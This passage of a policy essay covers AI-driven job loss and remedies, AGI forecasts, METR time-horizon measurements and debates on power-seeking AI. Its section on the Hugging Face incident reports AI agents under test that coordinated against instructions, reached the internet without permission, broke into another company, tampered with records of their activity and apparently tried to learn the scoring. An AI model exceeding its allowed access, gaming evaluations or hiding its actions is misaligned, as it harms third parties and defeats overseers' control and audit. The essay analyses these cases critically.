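Opponents of waiting conclude from the same gap among young workers that the harm has already begun and the law is late. The gap has kept widening, it is largest where people use AI to automate, and it is specific to the young. Those facts make some effect of AI likely but don't establish its size. With all three adjustments, the estimate could be anything from a loss of 19 points to a small gain.

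The data so far show little sign that older workers will be next, though calling young workers "canaries" also implies that. For people aged 26 to 30, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 5 points, which could be due to chance. There was almost no gap for workers over 35. Some German managers expected to hire fewer experienced people, which is a reason to keep watching, but this was only a forecast.

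Both camps have reason to want better statistics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent employment records for everyone, with ages and occupations. In 2024 Frazier wanted Congress to fund long-term studies of AI in the workplace by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which then had no tool for tracking displacement by AI. Requiring employers to report job losses could also help, as long as the reports covered jobs they had stopped filling as well as layoffs. Better records would shorten the third and fourth steps in the accounting firm's example from years to months. They would help less with the sixth step, because employers who adopt AI differ from those who don't in many other ways.

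A legislature that waits for economists to agree on the cause could therefore wait a long time, and for some laws it doesn't need to. The case for a tax on automation depends on AI being the reason firms hire fewer people, but a graduate who can't find work needs the same unemployment benefits whether the employer chose software, an experienced remote worker, or nobody.

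## Which job-loss measures must be ready before the losses

Measures against job loss also differ in how long they take to prepare. The table lists six, roughly from shortest to longest preparation time.

| Measure | Needed beforehand | Cost of a late start |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of AI-related job cuts | A legal duty, a definition and an office to collect the reports | Years of missing records |
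| Advance notice of layoffs | A legal duty that already applies on the day of the decision | The worker's head start |
| Unemployment insurance | Money, and state computers that can handle new rules | Income, which back payments can partly restore |
| Wage insurance | Eligibility rules, and records of old and new pay | The chance to get people back to work quickly |
| Retraining | Courses, teachers and employers who will hire the trainees | Several years of a working life |
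| Tax on automation | A workable definition of what to tax | Jobs that firms have automated and won't restore |

Some measures that are quick to write must still be in place before the job losses begin. Congress could lengthen the notice period for layoffs in a few pages, but that would not help people who had already lost their jobs. Unemployment benefits, by contrast, can still help people if they arrive late.

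### Reports and advance notice

Under the Warner–Hawley bill, major companies and federal agencies would report AI-related job losses every quarter, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025). CIO Dive described the draft as covering public companies, which would have 30 days after each quarter to report how many people they had laid off largely because of AI. Such a layoff in January would be reported by the end of April. In the accounting firm example, the first sign came after about ten months, from private records.

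That firm might never appear in these reports, though, because it had no layoffs. It could well be a partnership too, as many accounting and law firms are, and a duty on public companies wouldn't apply to a partnership. Warner's office says the bill covers "job effects", including layoffs and displacement. That could include positions an employer stops filling, but the final definition might still exclude them.

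New York has already tried a simpler version. Employers there must give 90 days' notice of large layoffs, and since March 2025 they have had to state on the form whether automation contributed. None of the employers that filed in the first few months said that it had. AI may not have eliminated any of those jobs, but companies also have reason to avoid bad publicity. Other companies may exaggerate AI's role to impress investors. Such reports are weak evidence of AI's total effect on jobs, and it would be a mistake to make benefits depend on them.

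In March 2026, Senator Mark Warner and his co-signers asked for AI questions in existing government surveys (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Employers would state how many of their hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to their use of AI, along with the occupations and wages of people who joined or left. These questions would cover reduced hiring as well as layoffs. Employers could still give self-serving answers, but they would have less reason to if the government published only totals.

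Measurement has to begin before the losses, whichever method Congress prefers, because a survey that starts in 2029 can't establish how many graduates a firm was hiring for AI-exposed work in 2026.

Advance notice helps workers more directly. Federal law requires many employers to warn people 60 days before a mass layoff, which gives them time to look for work or apply for a course while they still have a wage. In *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, Leibenluft (2026) proposes stronger incentives for firms to give longer warnings. Leibenluft worked on the budget in the Biden White House and is sympathetic to government help, but this proposal doesn't depend on agreement about AI, since notice is useful whatever the reason for the layoff. Notice would again do nothing when a firm shrinks by hiring fewer people.

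California's 2026 ban on dismissals decided by AI alone addresses automated firing, an urgent harm, but does not limit how many people employers dismiss. An employer can still replace 200 clerks with software, as long as a person makes the decision. The ban is therefore a poor reason to think that California has dealt with displacement.

### Unemployment insurance and wage insurance

Every state already has unemployment insurance, which pays laid-off workers part of their old wage, usually for no more than 26 weeks. Congress can raise or extend the payments quickly in an emergency, but the states' computers limit what it can do. In 2020 it added a flat $600 a week because many states couldn't quickly calculate a percentage of each person's earnings. As a result, many people received more than they had earned at work. Replacing those computers takes years, but the new ones would be useful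 in any recession.

Unemployment insurance has a more serious gap for people AI may already have affected. Applicants generally need recent earnings from a job they lost, so graduates who haven't found a first job get nothing. Reduced hiring of young people is the best-documented loss that AI may have caused, and neither longer notice of layoffs nor higher unemployment benefits would help them. A payment for first-time job seekers would help, and Congress could create one without mentioning AI.

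Unemployment benefits also don't cover most of what displaced workers lose. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a 2005 Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, attributed most of their losses to lower pay in their next jobs. Wage insurance covers part of the difference between their old and new pay for a limited time. If a scheme pays half the difference for two years, someone who goes from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one receives an extra $5,000 a year.

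The United States has tried this for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit, who should otherwise have been similar. Leibenluft recounts that eligibility raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17 percent in the first two years, but the effect then faded. Eligibility also raised total earnings by $18,000 over four years, and the government got back more in revenue than it spent.

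That result is unusually good for a labour programme. Wage insurance makes a lower-paid job worth taking soon after a layoff, before long unemployment damages a person's prospects, so a scheme that starts two years late misses much of the benefit. Wage insurance also depends on other jobs being available, so results from a time when imports hurt particular industries may not hold if AI displaces people across most office work.

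### What happened after the surge in Chinese imports

American towns that made furniture, textiles and electronics lost much of their work to Chinese competitors in the early 2000s. In *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) estimate that this competition eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the total decline in manufacturing. This "China shock" was modest relative to the whole American workforce but very large in some places. Each standard deviation of exposure to Chinese imports displaced about one in seven manufacturing workers by 2019, and more than a third of manufacturing workers faced a shock at least that large.

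The surge in Chinese imports levelled off around 2010, but its effect on manufacturing jobs kept worsening until 2013 and was still there in 2018, according to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021). Few displaced workers moved to healthier places or industries, although many economists had expected them to. NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025) reports that moves into other sectors accounted for only 14 percent of the decline in manufacturing employment.

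The exposed places eventually regained as many jobs as they had lost. But the new jobs were mostly in lower-paid services, and they went largely to young people and immigrants. Most of the original factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, and their earnings grew more slowly. A legislator who looked only at the number of jobs would have seen a recovery and missed that it largely did not benefit those workers.

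Autor and colleagues also found that 56 percent of the long decline in manufacturing employment came from fewer young people entering it. So reduced hiring of juniors can be an early stage of a decades-long decline. It can also be temporary, and the American data on AI don't yet distinguish the two.

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962, almost forty years before the China shock, to give people who lost jobs to imports extra income and free training. But according to Leibenluft, the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

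Eligibility was a large part of the problem. A group of workers had to petition the government, which decided whether they had lost their jobs because of trade, and even successful applicants often waited months or years for help. The original rule was so strict that officials approved none of the 26 petitions from the first six years. Congress loosened the rule in 1974, and officials approved nearly 700,000 workers in 1980. In 1981 Congress cut the payments and the Reagan administration judged claims more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent to below 15 percent. Service workers became eligible only in 2009, when the surge in imports was almost over. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

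TAA is better evidence about slow, narrow help than about laws passed too late, because it was in place in time and still failed to reach most of the people who needed it.

A copy of it for AI would probably work worse. Imports at least leave customs records, but an official would have to decide whether ten clerks at one firm lost their jobs because of software, remote work or weak demand, and economists haven't settled that question even for the whole country. Leibenluft proposes presuming that people in high-risk occupations qualify, and giving most of the help to all displaced workers regardless of the cause. Some of the money would go to people whom AI hadn't harmed, but they would also be out of work.

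### What retraining returned

For a long time, the evidence on how TAA affected the people it did reach looked bad. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, after counting the programme's cost and the earnings participants gave up while training. But the evaluation followed participants for only four years, which included the worst recession in decades, and people who chose TAA may have differed from those who didn't.

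Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided the last problem. The Labor Department assigned each petition to an investigator, and some investigators were much more lenient than others, so similar groups of workers from the same industry could get different answers by luck. Hyman used these differences to estimate the programme's effect from 20 years of records on about 300,000 displaced workers.

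Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income while they studied, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who hadn't retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. Their advantage in annual earnings had disappeared by the end of the ten years, but only in states where training was short. Hyman attributes the disappearance to the new skills becoming obsolete.

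Hyman estimated an annual return of 0 to 9.1 percent after costs, so at the low end society only broke even. He considered the range a lower bound, partly because some approved workers never took up the benefits. The result is respectable for a programme that most experts had dismissed, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that displaced workers can simply "retool". Because so few people took part, it is also compatible with the Brookings finding that TAA's effect on average income in exposed areas was "vanishingly small".

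Good training takes longer to set up than cash benefits. Leibenluft points to programmes that train people for particular industries in close partnership with employers. These have large and lasting benefits but are intensive and fairly expensive. Even distributing money can be slow. In the 1990s, a fund for communities that lost jobs after the North American trade agreement took more than three years to write its guidelines and begin paying out. If a government started setting up training only after the layoffs and took that long, a worker who lost a job at 58 and then took a two-year course would be 63 before looking for a new one.

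Two senators have proposed funds for this kind of help. Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would collect money from AI companies and spend part of it on training workers, and Warner has proposed a National Workforce Transition Fund. Starting either fund early would leave time to find out which courses work. But TAA's record suggests that money alone would not be enough, and that both funds would also need admission rules a laid-off worker could satisfy in days.

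Unions and employers can do some of this without Congress. In the 1960s, the meatpacking company Armour had an automation fund set up through collective bargaining. The people running it learned from early failures how to combine retraining with help moving to another town. Few workers have that option now because union membership in private companies has fallen so much.

### Taxing automation while workers adjust

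A tax on automation is meant to slow job losses. According to three economic models, such a tax should be temporary and have most of its effect in the first decade or so, but the reasons differ among the models.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) assumes that people choose a routine or non-routine occupation before they start work and can never switch. In the model, "robots" means any technology that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive. As robots become cheaper in the model, routine workers' pay falls further behind that of non-routine workers.

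The government would like to compensate routine workers, but it can observe only people's incomes. If it is generous to everyone who earns $35,000, a highly paid engineer can cut her hours until she earns $35,000 and benefit too. A tax on robots narrows the gap between engineers' and routine workers' hourly pay. The engineer then gains less from cutting her hours, so the government can be more generous to routine workers.

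The robot tax is worthwhile only while people who chose routine work in the past are still in the labour force. Helping them can't draw anyone into a declining occupation, because they have already made their choice, but equally generous help for the next generation could. If the tax starts after the older workers have retired, it would protect nobody. Rebelo and colleagues also warn that every later government would have a reason to break the original promise and keep taxing robots.

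Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, let workers change jobs, but slowly. Once a machine can do a job, the worker's wage can't stay above the cost of using the machine. If A is the machine's productivity and τ is the tax rate:

wage in the automated job = (1 + τ) / A

If the machine can do an hour's work for $20, an 8 percent tax raises the worker's hourly wage from $20 to $21.60. The worker still earns less than before the machine arrived, but the wage falls more gradually.

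Workers leave these jobs at a constant rate, α, so the share who remain after t years is e^(−αt). Lehr and Restrepo estimated from the history of routine jobs since 1985 that α was only 2.7 percent a year. At that rate, about three quarters of the workers remain after ten years and half remain after 26. The tax helps most at the beginning, when nearly everyone is still in the affected jobs, and the government should reduce it as they leave. If workers moved faster, the case for going slowly would be weaker. Colombia cut its tariffs sharply in 1990, and Lehr and Restrepo calculated that cutting them so quickly would have been right only if workers had moved at about 20 percent a year. The actual rate was about 3 percent.

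Slower technological progress itself has no benefit in this model, however. A small tax mostly prevents automation where the machine is barely cheaper than the worker, so society loses little output. Slower progress makes every machine worse, including those that would have been much cheaper than workers. The model therefore doesn't support pausing AI development to protect jobs.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, justify a tax on automation even for a government that doesn't care about inequality. In their model, displaced workers expect to earn more once they find new work, but can't borrow enough against that future income. A dollar lost today therefore hurts them much more than a dollar lost in ten years. Firms ignore this when they decide how quickly to automate, so they automate too quickly. A tax delays some of the workers' losses until they can better bear them.

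| Model | Workers' difficulty | Best tax on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | They can't change occupation | 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% from 2028, 0.6% from 2038, then zero |
| Lehr and Restrepo, for routine jobs | They leave declining jobs slowly | 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1% by 2020 in the quickest phase-out |
| Beraja and Zorzi | They move slowly and can't borrow enough | About 5% at first, 7% after ten years, roughly zero by year 25 |

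The tax has small benefits in Beraja and Zorzi's model. It lengthens the half-life of the transition to automation from 16 years to 22. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. Wage supplements could help displaced workers as much, but they would cost an average of about $20,000 per displaced worker and require a budget many times larger than TAA's.

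*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives another reason for a tax, which is that laid-off workers are also customers. According to the paper, if one of N firms in a market automates, it bears only 1/N of the resulting loss in demand. With ten firms, it bears a tenth, and the tax should charge it for the other nine tenths. The paper suggests spending on both short-term payments and longer-term retraining, because generous payments alone might weaken people's incentive to retrain.

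*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) presents a model that leaves room to delay a tax on AI. In the model, the tax becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones. According to the paper, rapid progress in AI could soon bring this about.

The case for a tax also fits the American data poorly so far. In the model by Rebelo and colleagues, the tax protects established workers who can't switch occupation, but the payroll records show little harm to workers over 35. A 22-year-old who can't find a programming job has more time to train for something else. The models are a good reason to act early in a wave of displacement among established workers, but they can't show that one has begun.

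A legislature would also have to define what it was taxing, which is difficult because the same technology can help workers or replace them. An accountant may use an AI subscription to check her work, and her employer may use the same subscription to avoid replacing a colleague who leaves. The models assume that a legislature can tax only the technology that replaces workers. Lower taxes on labour would avoid much of this difficulty. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that such cuts could raise employment much more than the capital tax cuts the United States made between 2000 and 2018, although they also favoured an additional tax on automation.

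### The case against special measures for AI

Advisor Perspectives' *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) accepts that many jobs will disappear, but argues that governments shouldn't try to prevent this, because higher productivity makes higher living standards possible. The taxes in the models are low and temporary, which partly supports this argument. Beraja and Zorzi estimated that the best possible tax would raise social welfare by only 0.20 percent. A legislature could easily lose more than that by setting the wrong rate or failing to repeal the tax on time.

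Past forecasts are another reason for caution. Hyman cites a 2016 projection by the White House's economic advisers that 1.3 million truck drivers would have to compete with self-driving vehicles by 2026. That year is nearly over, and human drivers still move almost all American freight. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but radiologists are still in demand. A government that had acted on either prediction would have pushed people out of good careers.

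But economists made the opposite mistake about Chinese imports by assuming that displaced workers would adjust. A legislator can't correct for both errors by trusting all forecasts less. It makes more sense to choose measures that would be worth having under either outcome, and most of those cover workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. President Nixon proposed in 1973 to phase out TAA and offer better unemployment benefits to everyone. Leibenluft takes a similar position on AI, arguing that it would be perverse to give a highly paid professional who lost a job to AI much more than a low-paid worker who lost one for another reason.

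This is a strong argument against a separate benefit for victims of AI, but a weaker one for postponement, because the general safety net has to exist before anyone can rely on it. The American safety net pays nothing to graduates who have never found work and, now that TAA has lapsed, nothing to make up for lower wages in the next job. Leibenluft also observes that TAA served as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the losses. Promising that general programmes will help could become the same kind of excuse.

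A tax on automation can probably wait while established workers keep their jobs. But officials could need a year or more to define what it would cover, and they can do this without collecting the tax. To find out quickly if older workers began to fare worse, they would also need the reports and survey questions already in place.

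## How much time remains before AGI-level risks

The premise that enough time remains before AGI-level risks rests mostly on forecasts. Payroll records can show, though slowly, whether older workers are losing jobs to AI, but nobody has an equivalent record for AGI risk. Published forecasts of AGI range from next year to the second half of the century, and forecasters often define AGI differently.

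### What the forecasters are predicting

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most distant dates. In April and May, the institute questioned AI scientists, economists, other specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. To count as AGI, a system had to be commercially available and able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

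The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If the panel did agree, that expert expected it to happen in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

People tend to quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying the two answers gives, very roughly, a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40 percent chance by 2050, so the date with even odds is closer to 2057. The panelists also had to predict what other panelists would say, so their date could be some time after the system itself arrives. The institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its first account of the panel, because of an error about a question framed this way.

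The AI Futures Project is a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. One author estimated a 60 percent chance that such an AI will exist by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible.

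In November the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In the new forecast, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, all the forecasters think that an AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 other researchers, some of them at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave no date for AGI in a September paper. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report instead that "tentative" extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They also think people should take seriously the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research within a few years.

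Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, has two AGI questions. The easier one requires an AI to pass for human in conversation, do well on language and mathematics tests, and learn an old video game. The harder one requires a longer, more adversarial conversation test and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Forecasters there have generally expected AI to meet the harder standard several years after the easier one.

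| Forecast | Event | Assumption | Chance or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Affordable AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the panel agrees | It happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one author | AI can replace a leading company's programmers | Developers go as fast as is feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
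| AI Futures Project, November | AI can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI automates AI research projects that take months | Recent trends continue | Mid-2028 |

These forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. Programming is one occupation among hundreds, so a forecaster can expect automated programming in 2029 and AGI in 2045 without contradiction. The harder Metaculus question would stay open even if AI could do every office job, as long as no robot could build the car it requires.

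Most of the widest gap between forecasts comes from a real disagreement about the speed of progress, especially about how much AI will speed up AI research, rather than from different definitions of AGI. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds of reaching AGI by the end of 2027, while the institute's panel gives about one in five by 2039. Yet the AI Futures Project's standard is stricter in one respect, because it refers to top experts and the institute's refers to the 90th percentile. The institute's conditions about price, commercial release and agreement might add a few years, but hardly twenty.

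Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also change a lot. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. This November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. A committee can't plan its drafting around forecasts that change this much within a few months.

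### How METR measures what AI can do

Many of these forecasts rely on the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks in software and research, from ones that take a person a second to ones that take 16 hours.
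2. People with the relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an even chance.

The curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

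Here t is the time a human takes, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 10 hours and β is 1. The model then succeeds on 91 percent of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of tasks that take two and a half hours, and 20 percent of tasks that take 40 hours. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. An employer who needs dependable work would care more about the 80 percent horizon.

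In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes, and the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours 20 minutes, though METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The record was about 12 hours when Fox wrote *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (2026). In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

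To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and the strongest models now fail few of the tasks in its suite. If the suite had ten 16-hour tasks and a model solved five, those tasks alone would imply a horizon of 16 hours, with β at 1. If it solved seven, they would imply 37 hours, so two more successes would more than double the estimate. METR could add tasks that take weeks, but Fox notes that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate. Someone also has to pay experts to spend weeks on them.

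Extending the trend past 16 hours is therefore guesswork. If the trend continued, reaching 160-hour tasks, about a month's work, would take 3.3 more doublings. That would take 23 months at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, or 13 months at one every four months, the faster rate that METR thought possible for 2024.

A long time horizon on software tasks does not amount to AGI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledged that AI's abilities vary greatly by type of task, and its data on areas such as self-driving were less robust. In its August update, the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

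The general direction is less uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

There is limited evidence that the slower forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress and the faster ones have overestimated it. The institute's experts and superforecasters expected the best 80 percent horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from one and a half in April. METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The AI Futures Project, which had predicted faster progress, graded its own *AI 2027* scenario in August and found that progress had been only 70 to 90 percent as fast as predicted.

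### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though people still ran the process and used the models mostly as assistants.

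This report was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project changed its mind in November, though the group said that many other factors also influenced it. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4 percent chance. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who studies the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

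The finding has serious limits, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several that METR itself stated. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make progress in 2026 look faster by comparison. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident of that. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He may be right, but without that evidence legislators have to rely on METR's judgement about one company.

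Small differences in such estimates can lead to large differences in forecasts. Kokotajlo's simple model in the August update assumes that AI currently speeds up programmers by a factor of 2, which he calls an "uplift" of 2. It also assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and it treats an uplift of 20 as the arrival of an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, moves the date to spring 2030. Keeping the uplift at 2 but doubling every ten months moves it to early 2030. None of these inputs is well measured, and the evidence for some of them includes surveys in which employees estimated their own productivity.

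Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI did all AI research. Better AI would act as a larger research workforce and build still better AI, but new ideas would also become harder to find. A quantity called r compares these two effects. Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. They cite estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held back progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

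Several obstacles could slow or prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion. Testing new ideas requires experiments that use computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an explosion looks impossible if those experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, and that nobody knows whether they do. Training a model can also take three months or more, however quickly its designers think. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that growth that runs away in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, although growth could still be faster than exponential without doing so.

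### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and accessed the internet without permission. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information, and then tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

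There were other such cases. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests.

OpenAI lost control of these agents in a limited setting. They attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and they cooperated when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI's isolation measures failed, and the company took a week to trace the attack to itself.

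But OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, so the incident is better evidence that AI can exceed a task's limits than that it will turn to crime unprompted. The agents were apparently only trying to get a good score, and they didn't establish a lasting presence outside OpenAI's control. They also weren't AGI, since even the later GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete. The incident doesn't establish that AI could overpower humanity or that it would try.

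Systems that nobody would count as AGI attacked another company, which makes "How long until AGI?" a less useful question for legislators. AGI is the wrong event for Congress to wait for. Oversight may also be getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that it is becoming more difficult to understand why the models do what they do.

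### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, made the best-known case for a slow transition in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they meant that people will control AI and that its effects will unfold over decades. They still considered it important, comparing it with electricity and the internet.

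They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use those products well. A laboratory may invent methods quickly, but people learn to use the products well only as fast as they and their institutions change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Hospitals and banks have even more reason to go slowly, because their mistakes can do serious harm.

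Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to loss of control. They argue that an AI has to perform reliably on less important decisions before a company trusts it with consequential ones, so a system that followed its instructions absurdly literally would visibly fail long before it had any power. Companies can also restrict what a system has access to, monitor it, and install automatic shutoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment (an AI whose aims conflict disastrously with people's) as a speculative risk, and prefer making society more resilient over restricting who may build powerful models.

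This argument is strong for jobs, because an accountant keeps her job until her employer reorganises the work. It also applies to many forms of AGI risk that depend on people giving AI authority. Chan and colleagues accept part of the argument, allowing that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology much because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time.

AI companies are the main exception. They can use an improved model in their own research almost immediately, with no customers to persuade. The Hugging Face agents caused damage during a test, before anyone had decided to trust them with anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better isolation would have stopped the agents, and that companies will learn from this failure as they have from others. That is reasonable as long as the failures stay small enough for companies to learn from them.

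Their essay is also a poor argument for total deferral, because they treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself and support measures that produce evidence, such as whistleblower protections.

### Doubts about power-seeking

Philosophers have questioned whether advanced AI would try to take power. Those who think it would usually argue that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI with almost any goal will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reasoning leaves out two steps.

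Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI that would find power useful wouldn't necessarily pursue it at others' expense. The catastrophic argument also requires an AI that would seek permanent control over humanity, which very few people want even for themselves. An AI that pursued some power might stop far short of that.

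Defenders usually answer that AI will have the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that it often will, in minor ways. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The known examples of training gone wrong mostly involve simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. A catastrophe would require an AI that places far too little value on not disempowering people, or so much value on something else that nothing can outweigh it. He finds no good argument that training will produce such an AI.

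Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would misunderstand instructions as badly as the AI imagined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which gives everyone tumours to cure cancer quickly. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That last piece of evidence is weak, since an AI can explain why an action is wrong and take it anyway. The Hugging Face agents could presumably have explained why computer crime is wrong. Their behaviour is also relevant to Thorstad's first step, since they acquired unauthorized access because it helped with a narrow goal, at another company's expense. It doesn't support the second step, from taking unauthorized access to seeking control over humanity.

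Thorstad's paper is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that catastrophe follows almost automatically from building capable AI. But he doesn't estimate the risk, and a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it fails. The version of the argument he examines, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has six premises. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 26 percent chance. At 50 percent each, it would have less than 2 percent. Both figures are too high to ignore when the catastrophe would be permanent. People can also misuse a powerful model that doesn't seek power.

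### Why a median date is the wrong number

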